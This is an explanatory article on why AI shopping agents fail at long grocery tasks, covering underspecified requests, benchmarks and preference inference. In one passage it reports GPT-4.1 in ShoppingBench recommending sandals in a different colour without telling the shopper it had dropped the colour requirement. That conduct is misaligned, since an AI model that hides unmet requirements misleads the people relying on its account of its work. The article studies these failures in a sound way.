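# Why AI assistants fail at long everyday tasks such as household shopping

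## What an assistant is asked to do when it shops for a household

An AI shopping assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that helps a person find and buy goods. The first ones mostly answered questions and recommended products. Newer ones also search a store, fill a cart and, where the shopper and the store allow it, pay. These newer assistants are agents, meaning AI models that work towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools (such as a product search, a cart or a payment service) and reading the results.

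Buying a week's groceries for a household is harder than it seems because it involves dozens of small choices that depend on one another. The person who usually does the shopping knows who eats what, what is still in the cupboard and what the family got tired of last month, but a request of one or two sentences contains very little of this. The agent can misread the request, guess wrongly about what the shopper left out, misjudge whether to ask, handle conflicting wishes badly, or make mistakes in planning the basket or carrying out the plan. Even a finished basket can be hard to judge.

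### Shopping agents in late 2026

Groceries were an early test for shopping assistants. In December 2025 OpenAI put the delivery company Instacart inside ChatGPT. A user can ask for apple pie ingredients, and the Instacart app assembles a cart from local stores, which the user reviews and pays for without leaving the chat. In February 2026 Uber Eats released a tool that turns a typed list, a handwritten note or a screenshot of a recipe into a basket. Axios' *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026) treats the launch as a step from recommending towards planning and acting. Google's shopping agent could not put more than one item in a cart until March 2026, when it also gained live product data to deal with the out-of-stock and pricing errors of earlier versions, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart, Tesco and Albertsons Turn Dinner Questions Into Instant Carts*. The Next Web's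 *Instacart says AI-built carts beat its $115 average basket* reports that Instacart and its competitor Shipt both released assistants on 9 September that fill a cart from a sentence or a photo.

Shopping requests have become less specific. Someone who photographs a shopping list has already done the planning, and the software only has to match each line to a product. Instacart's new assistant, Clementine, also takes requests that leave nearly every decision open, such as "order my usuals" and "I need a week of budget-friendly kid lunches" (Modern Retail, 2026).

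Instacart's assistant leaves the purchase to the shopper and finalizes nothing without their explicit action, according to Instacart's *From idea to your cart in seconds*. General-purpose agents go further. Meta's Muse, released in September 2026, can complete a purchase once the user authorizes it. OpenAI's Wallet, introduced in November, connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets an agent pay within limits that a person sets, Wahba (2026) reported for Fortune in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*.

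Stores can also block an assistant. Amazon blocked Muse in September, after Meta declined to leave Amazon out of the service. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (Maruccia, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse captured customers' credentials and shopped without identifying itself. Meta had said that the model never sees a password. Shopping agents also threaten Amazon's advertising revenue, which was $68 billion in 2025, because sponsored listings are worth little if no person looks at the page. Amazon is working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, and eBay is moving to restrict independent agents from completing purchases, according to Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents*.

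Others allow agents, at least partly. Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026) notes that Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, welcomed Muse. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes several positions in between: QVC lets agents complete purchases, the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout, and Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket when a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini. Grocery Dive cites an analysis by the firm AstraWorks in which agents reach 11 grocery retailers, including Publix and H-E-B, mostly through Instacart.

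Few people are ready to let an agent pay. Wahba's article reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. The 23% comes from a Harris Poll survey of 2,065 US consumers for Visa, which *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) covered in September. The same survey found that 61% would trust Visa to manage agents' payments. Visa wants to process those payments, so the contrast between 23% and 61% suits its interests and warrants some caution, though the 23% itself warrants less.

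The 54% figure is less reliable. Wahba also cites an October poll that Morning Consult ran for Visa, but *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season's Secret Santa?* (Money Talks News, 2026) gives 54% from Visa's Morning Consult survey as the share of people comfortable with AI suggesting gift ideas, which is different from the share who have used it that way. Either two questions happened to produce the same number or somebody mixed them up.

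Other surveys gave mixed results. In the Morning Consult poll, 65% would let AI assist with their holiday shopping, while in a Bank of America survey, 72% did not plan to use it, up from 49% in 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*). The questions differ, and a person can be willing to accept help without planning to seek it. Both surveys also concern the holiday season, and 37% of the people in the Bank of America survey who did not plan to use AI said it takes away the personal side of giving. Colleen Kirk, a marketing professor whom Sataua interviewed, thinks AI is a more natural fit for buying groceries and household supplies. That seems plausible, but the holiday figures don't show whether she is right. AI assistants still account for under 1% of retailers' web visits, according to a Bain analysis from November that Wahba cites.

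### How an agent works

All these products run on roughly the same loop. To buy yogurt, for example, the agent starts with the shopper's request, any notes from earlier steps and the current contents of the cart. The model uses these to choose an action, such as searching for plain yogurt. The search tool returns a dozen products with sizes and prices. The model reads them, picks one and calls the cart tool, which returns either a new total or a message that the item is out of stock. The agent then updates its notes and starts the loop again.

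The model does only part of this work. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input text, makes the tool calls and keeps track of what has happened. The model's view of the store is limited to what the tools return and what the harness has kept. If an allergy is recorded in an account profile that no tool call opens, it has no effect on the basket.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the full record of one attempt, its trajectory, as a sequence:

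x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, x₂, … , o_T, x_T

Here x is the state of the agent and its surroundings at a given moment, a is an action and o is the result the agent observes. The state includes things outside the agent, such as the cart and the delivery booking, and the agent observes only part of it. A mistake in the agent's notes at x₃ can therefore still affect its choices at x₉₀.

The same work specifies a task in four parts: an outcome G that should hold at the end, invariants I that must hold wherever they apply, a set A of authorized actions, and a budget B for the resources that the run may use. For groceries, G is a delivered basket that feeds the family for a week. I contains conditions such as "nothing that will make a child ill". A might include searching, editing the cart and booking a delivery slot, but not changing the home address. B limits things like steps and computing time.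 (The family's spending target fits better under G, as part of what makes a basket a good one.)

In this formulation, an agent can reach G without completing the task acceptably, because it broke an invariant or did something outside A. If the task allows it, an agent can also stop safely without reaching G, by declining to continue or by handing the decision back to a person.

### How long a weekly shop is

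The horizon of a task is the smallest number of dependent actions needed to complete it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200. An ideal run takes eight actions, which include searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and checking out. If an agent takes fifty actions because it keeps failing at the price filter, the horizon is still eight, so a long log may only mean that the agent got stuck. Wang, Wen and colleagues also distinguish required from realized horizon, and note that repeated failures can make a task that requires twenty operations take eighty.

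When several independent tasks go into one job, Wang, Bai and colleagues add up their horizons and then add something more:

H(combined) = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ + ε

The extra term ε, which is never negative, stands for coordination, which means switching between tasks, checking that one has not disturbed another, and keeping track of what is done.

A weekly basket has about forty items. If the agent searches for each item, looks at the product details and adds it to the cart, that makes 120 actions. Each item takes fewer than the eight actions of a separate purchase because the family checks out once and doesn't compare ratings for basic groceries. The agent must also look up last week's order, book a delivery slot, compare the total with the budget and pay. The estimate is an order of magnitude higher than for the headphones, though it is rough and a store with a good reorder button would bring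 it down a lot.

Coordination also matters more in a grocery shop than the formula suggests, because the items depend on each other. Tortillas are a poor buy if the beans are out of stock. A pricier cheese on line 12 leaves less money for everything after it, and a substitution on line 31 may require rechecking the ingredients and the total. Errors can also build up, since a small chance of a mistake at each step becomes a large chance of at least one mistake over a hundred steps.

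A task's difficulty depends on more than its length. Wang, Bai and colleagues point out that a robot may fail after a handful of actions, while a web agent can handle the same number well. Wang, Wen and colleagues set no length threshold and count a task as long-horizon when its outcome depends on remembering information, keeping dependent parts consistent or recovering from problems across repeated interactions. The weekly shop meets all three criteria.

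### One household's request

Take an invented household of two adults and two children. One of the adults types:

"Do the weekly shop for the four of us, keep it around $150, healthier than last week, and get something nice for Saturday."

The message leaves out that one child has a tree-nut allergy, that one adult is vegetarian, that the cupboard already holds rice and pasta, and that delivery must come on Thursday evening. A sensible basket for the week has about 40 items. An order of this size is not unusual, given that Instacart reports an average order value of $113.

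The task is hard partly because the message leaves out information the assistant needs to do what the shopper wants. Researchers call such a request underspecified. A basket of almond granola, chicken for every dinner and three more bags of pasta, delivered on Wednesday morning, could satisfy every word of the message and still not be what the shopper wants. The four unstated facts are hidden requirements, which are needs missing from the request that the assistant could learn from a profile, a purchase history or a question to the shopper.

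"Healthier than last week" causes a different kind of problem because it could mean less sugar, more vegetables or fewer ready meals. "Something nice" could be a cake or a better dinner. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a similar problem in database work, in a study of agents running GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. Asked to show "churned users", meaning customers who have left, an agent counted everyone who had not logged in for 30 days, although the organization had its own definition. Even a written list leaves some room for interpretation. In Tom's Guide's *I gave ChatGPT, Gemini, and Alexa the same school supply list*, one of the results cost three times as much as another.

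The goals may also conflict. At this week's prices, $150 may not cover fresh fruit, vegetables, a special Saturday dinner and everything else that four people eat. If it doesn't, even an agent that knew everything about the family would have to overspend, drop the special dinner or buy a basket no healthier than the last one. Nobody can be sure from the message alone whether the goals conflict, because that depends on prices the agent sees only once it starts to search.

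Each of these calls for a different response, and the wrong one wastes the shopper's time or worse. Asking for the budget again doesn't help if the budget is too small, and weighing health against cost doesn't help if the agent never learned about the allergy. Wahba reports that in Visa's test of 22 shopping agents, many misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask.

### Hard constraints and soft preferences

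Some of the household's wishes are also more flexible than others. A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable basket must meet. A soft preference is a wish that the agent can trade off against others, such as a favorite brand that it can pass over when another brand is half the price.

| What the household needs or wants | In the request? | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| No tree nuts for the allergic child | No | Hard |
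| Meals without meat or fish for the vegetarian adult | No | Hard |
| Delivery on Thursday evening | No | Hard |
| No more rice or pasta than needed | No | Soft |
| A total of around $150 | Yes | Soft |
| Healthier than last week | Yes | Soft |
| Something nice for Saturday | Yes | Soft |

The vegetarian adult's diet is a hard constraint only on that person's meals, so chicken for the other three is fine as long as there are enough dinners without it. "Around $150" is a soft constraint that becomes harder as the total moves further from $150. Few people would mind $154, but most would object to $210. If the adult had written "no more than $150", it would have been a hard constraint.

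The distinction matters most when an agent compares baskets. It can combine soft preferences into a single score, so that a slightly more expensive basket wins if it is much healthier. But it has to apply hard constraints, like the invariants in the task specification above, before scoring, to rule out any basket that violates them. If the allergy were only a heavily weighted part of the score, a big enough saving could in principle outweigh it, and the agent would buy the almond granola because it was discounted.

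In this household everything the adult typed is soft, and all three hard constraints are among the things that the adult left out.

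## What the request leaves out

An agent that starts searching straight away may never learn about the allergy, the vegetarian adult or the Thursday delivery. It's safer to first work out what a good basket depends on, then check how much of that information the request includes.

### Four kinds of missing information

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), short for Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows, is a study of 33 office tasks by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models. It identifies four kinds of missing information that made agents fail or go in different directions. When the goal is missing, the agent doesn't know what to produce or what counts as finished. When a constraint is missing, it knows what to produce but not which limits or rules apply. When an input is missing, it can't tell which file, record or system to use. When context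 is missing, it lacks background that an insider takes for granted, such as local rules or the meaning of a term.

| Kind of gap | What the household's message leaves open |
|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as "healthier"; whether "something nice" is a cake or a better dinner |
| Constraint | The tree-nut allergy; the vegetarian adult's meals; delivery on Thursday evening; how far above $150 is too far |
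| Input | Which store to use; where to find last week's order |
| Context | What this family's weekly shop normally contains; the rice and pasta already in the cupboard |

The categories overlap a bit. The allergy is both a constraint on what may go into the basket and a background fact about the family. The scheme is most useful as a checklist, because an agent that only looks for unclear words will ask about "healthier" and "something nice" but not about nuts, since no word in the message refers to them.

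Pu and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from semantic ambiguity, in which a request has several valid readings and each leads to a complete answer. They study only underspecification, so their results apply more directly to the allergy than to the meaning of "something nice".

### Ranking the gaps

An agent can't chase every gap in a forty-item order. Pu and colleagues rank missing details with a short formula:

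priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A language model scores each detail 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality and for guessability. Criticality measures the damage from getting the detail wrong. It is 1 if the task fails, 0.5 if the result is worse, and 0 if the difference is cosmetic. Guessability measures whether the agent could work out the detail by itself. It is 1 if the answer is obvious, 0.5 if the agent could find it by looking around, and 0 if somebody has to tell the agent.

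Here is one way to score three of the household's gaps:

| Gap | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child's tree-nut allergy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Something nice for Saturday | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The brand of milk | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Nothing in the message hints at the allergy, and a wrong guess could make a child seriously ill. A dull Saturday treat would be a less serious mistake, and the agent can use earlier orders to help choose one. The adult may not have decided on the treat either. *Beyond expert users* (2026) assumes that first-time buyers rarely know everything that will matter to them until they see real options. If the agent buys the wrong brand of milk, the household can still use it.

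The scores depend on what the agent can open. If the account profile lists the allergy, its guessability rises to 0.5 and its priority drops to 0.5, although a mistake would be just as dangerous. The lower priority makes sense if the agent uses it only to decide what to ask the shopper, because the agent can look up the allergy instead. It doesn't justify checking the ingredients less carefully. The criticality scale also stops at "the task fails", so a file with the wrong name and an allergic reaction both score 1. For hard constraints, an agent should go by criticality alone and confirm the answer even when it seems easy to guess.

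Pu and colleagues designed the formula to choose which details to delete from test tasks. Using it to decide what an agent should find out goes beyond that purpose, but the same logic applies.

Agents don't seem to do this kind of ranking well by themselves. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Zhou (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses, but withheld some of the facts. Some of the withheld facts would change the best plan, while others were worded similarly but made no difference. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. Their first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of the tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start.

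### What a missing detail costs

To measure how much a missing detail hurts performance, Pu and colleagues started with tasks that agents could already do, so that a later failure would point to the missing detail rather than a lack of skill. The tasks came from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, where agents use a range of online tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing real code. From MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers kept only tasks that every reference model had solved at least once in three tries. Few models could finish the office tasks, so the researchers kept 13 on which models completed at least half of the checkpoints on average.

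A language model then split each request into separate details, scored them and removed one or two. The request for one office task, for example, was to create a payroll spreadsheet and calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The cut version still includes the names of both files and the spreadsheet's columns, but leaves out the calculation.

The researchers did not rely on wording to decide whether a gap mattered. They ran agents on each cut request several times and compared how the runs ended:

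- If every run fails, the gap is outcome-critical.
- If some runs succeed but the runs end in different states, it is divergent.
- If the runs succeed and all end in the same state, it is benign, because the agent can reliably fill it in.

In the household's order, the allergy would probably be outcome-critical, the Saturday treat divergent and the milk brand benign. Pu and colleagues also excluded cases where the deletion created a different but valid task. For instance, if the adult had never typed "healthier than last week", an ordinary basket would be a good answer.

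Of 233 office-task requests with information removed, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and the other 18 had become new tasks. The final collection has 285 requests from all three tests, and 121 of them are outcome-critical. The researchers chose that mix, so the average fall in success isn't an estimate of how often real requests fail.

Scores fell steeply on MCP-Atlas. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three tries. In the "can ask" columns, the agent could question a simulated user, a language model that had the full request and played the person who wrote it.

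| Model | Full request | One detail missing | One missing, can ask | Two details missing | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

One missing detail cuts the five models' average success rate from 96% to about 50%, and a second cuts it to 39%. When the models can ask questions, the averages recover to 71% and 73%. The recovery is larger with two details missing, probably because the user has more to supply, as Pu and colleagues suggest. The perfect scores in the first column result from how the researchers selected the tasks. Allowing three tries is also generous, since a family gets only one delivery.

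Outcome-critical gaps caused most of the damage. On MCP-Atlas tasks with these gaps, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% when it couldn't ask for the missing information and 70% when it could. On tasks with benign gaps, it did well either way. GPT-5.2 dropped from 95% to 85% on the benign tasks when it could ask, but there were only 20 of them, so the difference is two tasks.

The kind of information missing also made a difference. With a constraint missing, the five models solved only 31–37% of the MCP-Atlas tasks. With context missing, they solved 75–92%, but there were only about a dozen such cases. Context still matters for groceries, because a model can't work out what is in a family's cupboard from general knowledge, as it often can with an office convention such as how to write a date.

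### Why asking only partly helps

Asking helped much less on the other two tests. Average success on the office tasks fell from 66% to 30% when details were left out, and asking raised it only to 37%. On the code repairs, it fell from 91% to 73% and recovered to 79%. In a blog post about the study, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) suggest that a missing detail can cause further failures once the work has begun.

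On the code repairs, Gemini 3 Flash never asked the user a question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its runs. Other agents asked about the wrong things. A language model reviewed the runs that contained questions and judged that the agent had asked too little in 26% of them, and in 48% of those that failed.

Two features of the test probably make asking look more effective than it would be for a household. The agents' instructions warned them that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it, but a parent typing a grocery order gives no such warning. The simulated user was also unusually helpful. In Zhou's test, people replying to an incorrect plan failed 43% of the time to mention the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

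Pu and colleagues also calculated the gain per question, which is the rise in success divided by the number of questions asked across all runs. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 runs and gained 32 percentage points, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every run and gained only 0.07 points per question. It asked at least twice as many questions as Sonnet for the same 32-point gain.

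But a high ratio isn't always good. The highest in the study, 0.24, was for Gemini 3 Pro on the office tasks, where it asked questions in only 18% of runs and improved by less than five points. An agent that asks one useful question about delivery and then buys almond granola could also have a high ratio. The ratio also leaves out how much an interruption burdens the shopper, so it isn't enough on its own to judge whether a question is worth asking.

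Agents ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to help, but 124 when told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The share of checkpoints it passed also rose less in the second case, by 16.7 percentage points instead of 25.6.

### When vague wording is worse than silence

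Leaving a detail out can do less harm than mentioning it vaguely. Pu and colleagues compared the two on the office tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. In one task, the original request asked for sky blue header cells and gave the exact color code. One version dropped the color, another asked for "a specific shade of blue", and a third asked for "an appropriate color".

Across all the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of the requests with deleted details, 27.5% of those with generic wording and 19.2% of those with vague wording. Vague wording also produced the most outcome-critical gaps, 173 compared with 146 for deletion. Pu and colleagues think a phrase like "the file" leads the agent to settle confidently on some file, whereas a missing detail is easier to notice. The results are consistent with this explanation, but they come from a single model and don't measure its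 confidence, only its failures.

If the explanation is right, "something nice for Saturday" is a riskier phrase than it looks. An agent can buy an almond cake, and the cart will look complete because it has an item for every part of the message.

A second study from Scale AI found the same pattern in other models. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks. Of the gaps, 42% were missing details, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. Models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks with full information but only 4–24% if they had to decide for themselves when to ask. They tended to fill the gaps with confident assumptions and carry on.

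Their results also show that analyzing a request in advance misses many gaps that become visible only once the work is under way. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. A shopping agent also has to keep looking for gaps as it shops, because some will become visible only in the store. For example, it may find three kinds of tortilla and have no record of which one the family eats.

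Newer models handle incomplete requests much better. In the December 2026 ranking for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores about 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77%, and Claude Opus 4.6 38%. The accompanying text gives Opus 4.6 only 24%, so the new scores may not be comparable with the published study. Within the ranking, though, Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6. The benchmark uses coding and database tasks, so it provides little direct evidence about grocery shopping, but the older figures clearly understate what current agents can do with an incomplete request.

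### Shopping tests that hide part of the request

For years, tests of shopping agents couldn't detect this problem because they put every requirement in the request. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a simulated store with 1.18 million Amazon products. They showed paid workers a product and had them write an instruction for finding it, such as a request for black-and-blue sneakers under $90 that are good in the rain. The grader checked whether the agent chose the right type of product and whether its choice had the features, options and price limit from that instruction. The best model succeeded on 29% of tasks and human experts on 59%.

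*ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) made the errands harder by adding vouchers, budgets and orders that had to come from a single store. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 48.2% of the errands overall and on 30.4% of those with a voucher and a budget. A run still counted as a success if it met all the conditions in the instruction, so an agent could pass even if it ordered the household chicken for every dinner and almond granola.

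Agents sometimes guessed even when they had all the information they needed. One instruction in *ShoppingBench* asked for men's sandals in the color "twist". GPT-4.1 looked through ten products, didn't find that color and recommended a black pair as the best match, without telling the shopper that it had dropped the color requirement. Another product in the store came in "twist".

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests shopping agents on requests that leave out part of what the shopper wants. Researchers at Shopee, an online marketplace, built its 662 tasks from real Amazon products and reviews. Each task has about ten requirements. Roughly 60% of them are in the shopper's query, 20% are in a profile that the agent has to open with a tool, and 20% are in scripted answers, which the agent gets only if its question contains one of several trigger words. The agent can make up to 100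 tool calls and must end by recommending one product. It succeeds if it picks the intended product or another that meets every requirement.

In one task, a shopper wants a wireless charger. The query describes a micro-USB port as an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which the agent has to decode. The profile adds that the charger should be black and work with smartphones. The scripted answers add that it should have an average rating of at least 3.5 stars and USB connectivity.

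GPT-5.4 solved this task in 32 calls. Its first four questions produced nothing useful. In its fifth, it asked whether reviews had to mention charging the phone upright, which revealed the rating requirement because "reviews" was a trigger word. GPT-5.4 never learned about the USB requirement, but the charger it chose happened to meet it.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall accuracy, at 57.1%. The other columns show the percentage of requirements that each model's recommendations met, according to where the requirement was:

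| Model | Tasks solved | In the query | In the profile | In the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1 | 80.6 | 72.8 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0 | 88.1 | 69.8 | 70.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 39.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 64.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6 | 83.5 | 57.3 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 45.4 |

Every model did better on requirements the shopper wrote down than on those the model had to find out. The percentages of tasks solved are much lower than the other percentages because missing a single requirement usually fails the whole task.

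Requirements that the query only implied caused much of the difficulty. The seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy on tasks with at most one implied requirement, 36.1% on tasks with two, and 27.2% on tasks with three or more. The total number of requirements had no such effect. Accuracy was 34.8% on tasks with eight or nine requirements and 43.4% on tasks with eleven or more. Long lists therefore seem to be less of a problem than implied requirements, although tasks with many implied requirements may be harder in other ways too. The household's message is short and leaves much of what it requires implied.

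The seven models also struggled with exclusions, averaging about 35% on tasks that ruled out a particular feature, compared with 47% on plain product searches. "No tree nuts" is an exclusion, and the household's agent would first have to find out about it.

### Searching long or asking early

In *EComAgentBench*, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 ran about 15 to 17 searches per task and typically waited until about halfway through to ask the shopper anything, if they asked at all. The GPT models searched less and asked sooner. GPT-5.4 ran about seven searches per task and asked questions in every task, starting 6% of the way through.

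Models that search for a long time check more products but sometimes never reach a recommendation. Opus 4.6, for example, finished only 84.6% of its tasks. GPT-5.4 finished 99.4%, but asking many questions early barely improved its score on the requirements in the scripted answers. It met 70.9% of them, while Opus 4.6 met 68.6% and asked an average of 0.3 questions per task.

Each task has two such requirements on average, so Opus 4.6 can't have learned most of them by asking. It probably met them because a careful search on the visible details led it to the intended product, which also had the other features, just as the charger already had USB. This happens much less often with groceries. For example, searching for cheap, low-sugar granola doesn't make the result more likely to be free of almonds.

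### Reading the profile without using it

An agent can score low on scripted answers because it fails to ask the right question. The low scores on profile requirements have a less obvious cause, since the profile takes a single tool call to open and nearly every model opened it. Du and colleagues conclude that the agents had the information but often failed to use it when choosing a product. GPT-5 met 85.7% of the requirements in the query but only 58.6% of those in the profile.

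The researchers built each task around a real product that met all the requirements, so the agent never had to give up a requirement for lack of a suitable product. The scores may overstate the agents' ability, since a recommendation can match the profile by chance. But each task involves a single product, and most of the products are electronics or related goods, so the percentages themselves won't apply to a weekly shop.

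*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in conversations with a simulated shopper who reveals needs gradually and changes some of them. A language model graded each session from 0 to 2 on several skills. GPT-5 scored 1.68 for asking clarifying questions, 1.23 for keeping track of what it had learned and 1.09 for updating its constraints when the shopper's needs changed. GPT-5 reached a purchase decision in 71% of sessions. In sessions where the shopper gave up early, agents scored 1.25 for clarification, compared with 1.43 in the other sessions, but only 0.23 for keeping track, compared with 0.98.

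Saving the allergy in the household's account profile is therefore not enough. The agent might open the profile at the first step, then compare granolas by sugar and price sixty steps later and choose one with almonds. Yang and colleagues tested a system that keeps an explicit record of the shopper's requirements and guards against recommendations based on outdated ones. It succeeded in 82% of sessions, compared with 71% for GPT-5. A grocery agent could similarly keep "no tree nuts" on a short list and check the ingredients of each product against it before adding the product to the cart.

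## Inferring preferences from past purchases and other evidence

An agent can fill some gaps without asking, because a household's past orders are evidence of what it likes. Suppose a family has bought oat milk four times. Whether the agent should simply add it again depends on why the family bought it. If the price goes up, a family that prefers oat milk will probably still want it, while a family that was after the cheapest milk won't.

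### How a purchase becomes evidence

To get from a purchase to a preference, the agent needs a choice model, which gives the probability that a person with certain preferences picks each option. The usual model assumes that people pick better options more often, but not every time. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a general version of it. For a single purchase it comes down to:

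P(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all available options

Utility is how good an option is for this person, and β is how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the choice is random. If one of two milks is better by one unit of utility, the shopper picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

Economists have used this formula since the 1970s and call it the logit model. Machine learning researchers call it softmax. The two fields explain the randomness differently, according to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists assume that the shopper always picks the best option, and that the choice only looks random because an observer can't see everything the shopper sees. Machine learning researchers treat the randomness as part of how the person behaves.

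The agent can then apply Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of each explanation by how well it predicts the purchases. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between "prefers oat" and "buys what is cheap". The invented probabilities below show how much the price matters.

| Price of oat milk | Chance of each purchase if they prefer oat | Chance if they buy what is cheap | Belief in a real preference after four purchases |
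|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than dairy | 0.8 | 0.3 | 98% |
| On offer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 62% |

The first result is 0.8⁴ / (0.8⁴ + 0.3⁴), or 0.4096 / 0.4177, which is about 98%. A bargain hunter would rarely buy the more expensive milk four times, so those purchases are strong evidence that the shopper isn't one. Both kinds of shopper would buy discounted oat milk, so it would take about 33 such purchases to reach 98%.

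The calculation also assumes that the family made a fresh decision each time. If they chose oat milk once and then pressed a reorder button three times, the four purchases are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and one purchase at the higher price gives only 73%.

### From single choices to a week's shopping

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this idea to sequences of decisions. It starts with someone's behavior and infers the reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, that best explains it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and trains an agent to behave in ways that score well.

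Sequences matter because today's choice affects later ones. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the situation it leads to, with later rewards discounted:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the next situation and γ the discount. Q then replaces utility in the choice formula. This helps interpret the household's rice and pasta orders. An agent that looks only at recent orders might conclude that the family no longer likes pasta, whereas a model that includes what is in the cupboard can explain the same orders by a big purchase three weeks ago.

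Copying past behavior works badly when something changes, though it is simpler than inferring preferences. When a family's usual cheese sells out, an agent that has inferred they want a mild cheese that melts well can choose a replacement, but an agent with only a record of which cheese they buy can't. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million trips to infer what Google Maps users care about, including traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The inferred preferences improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

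But different reward functions can produce the same behavior. A family that buys plain yogurt every week may want less sugar or may just cook with it, and only the first explanation would help an assistant choose their cereal.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) raises two problems with inferring what people want by watching them. First, a robot shouldn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch them coffee, not want some itself. Second, the standard method assumes people act as if nobody were watching, which rules out teaching, such as showing the robot where the spare coffee beans are.

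Their alternative is an assistance game, in which a person and an agent act in the same environment and share one reward. The reward depends on parameters θ, which only the person knows. The agent starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches what the person does. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn.

The choice that best teaches a robot someone's preferences can differ from the choice that is best in the moment. In one example, a person makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth slightly more than one of each, 1.02 compared with 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of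 each, the robot can infer that they have little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1 that outweighs the 0.02 lost at the start.

Shoppers do something similar when they write "healthier than last week". The agent can use this message to interpret the old orders as well as to decide what to buy now.

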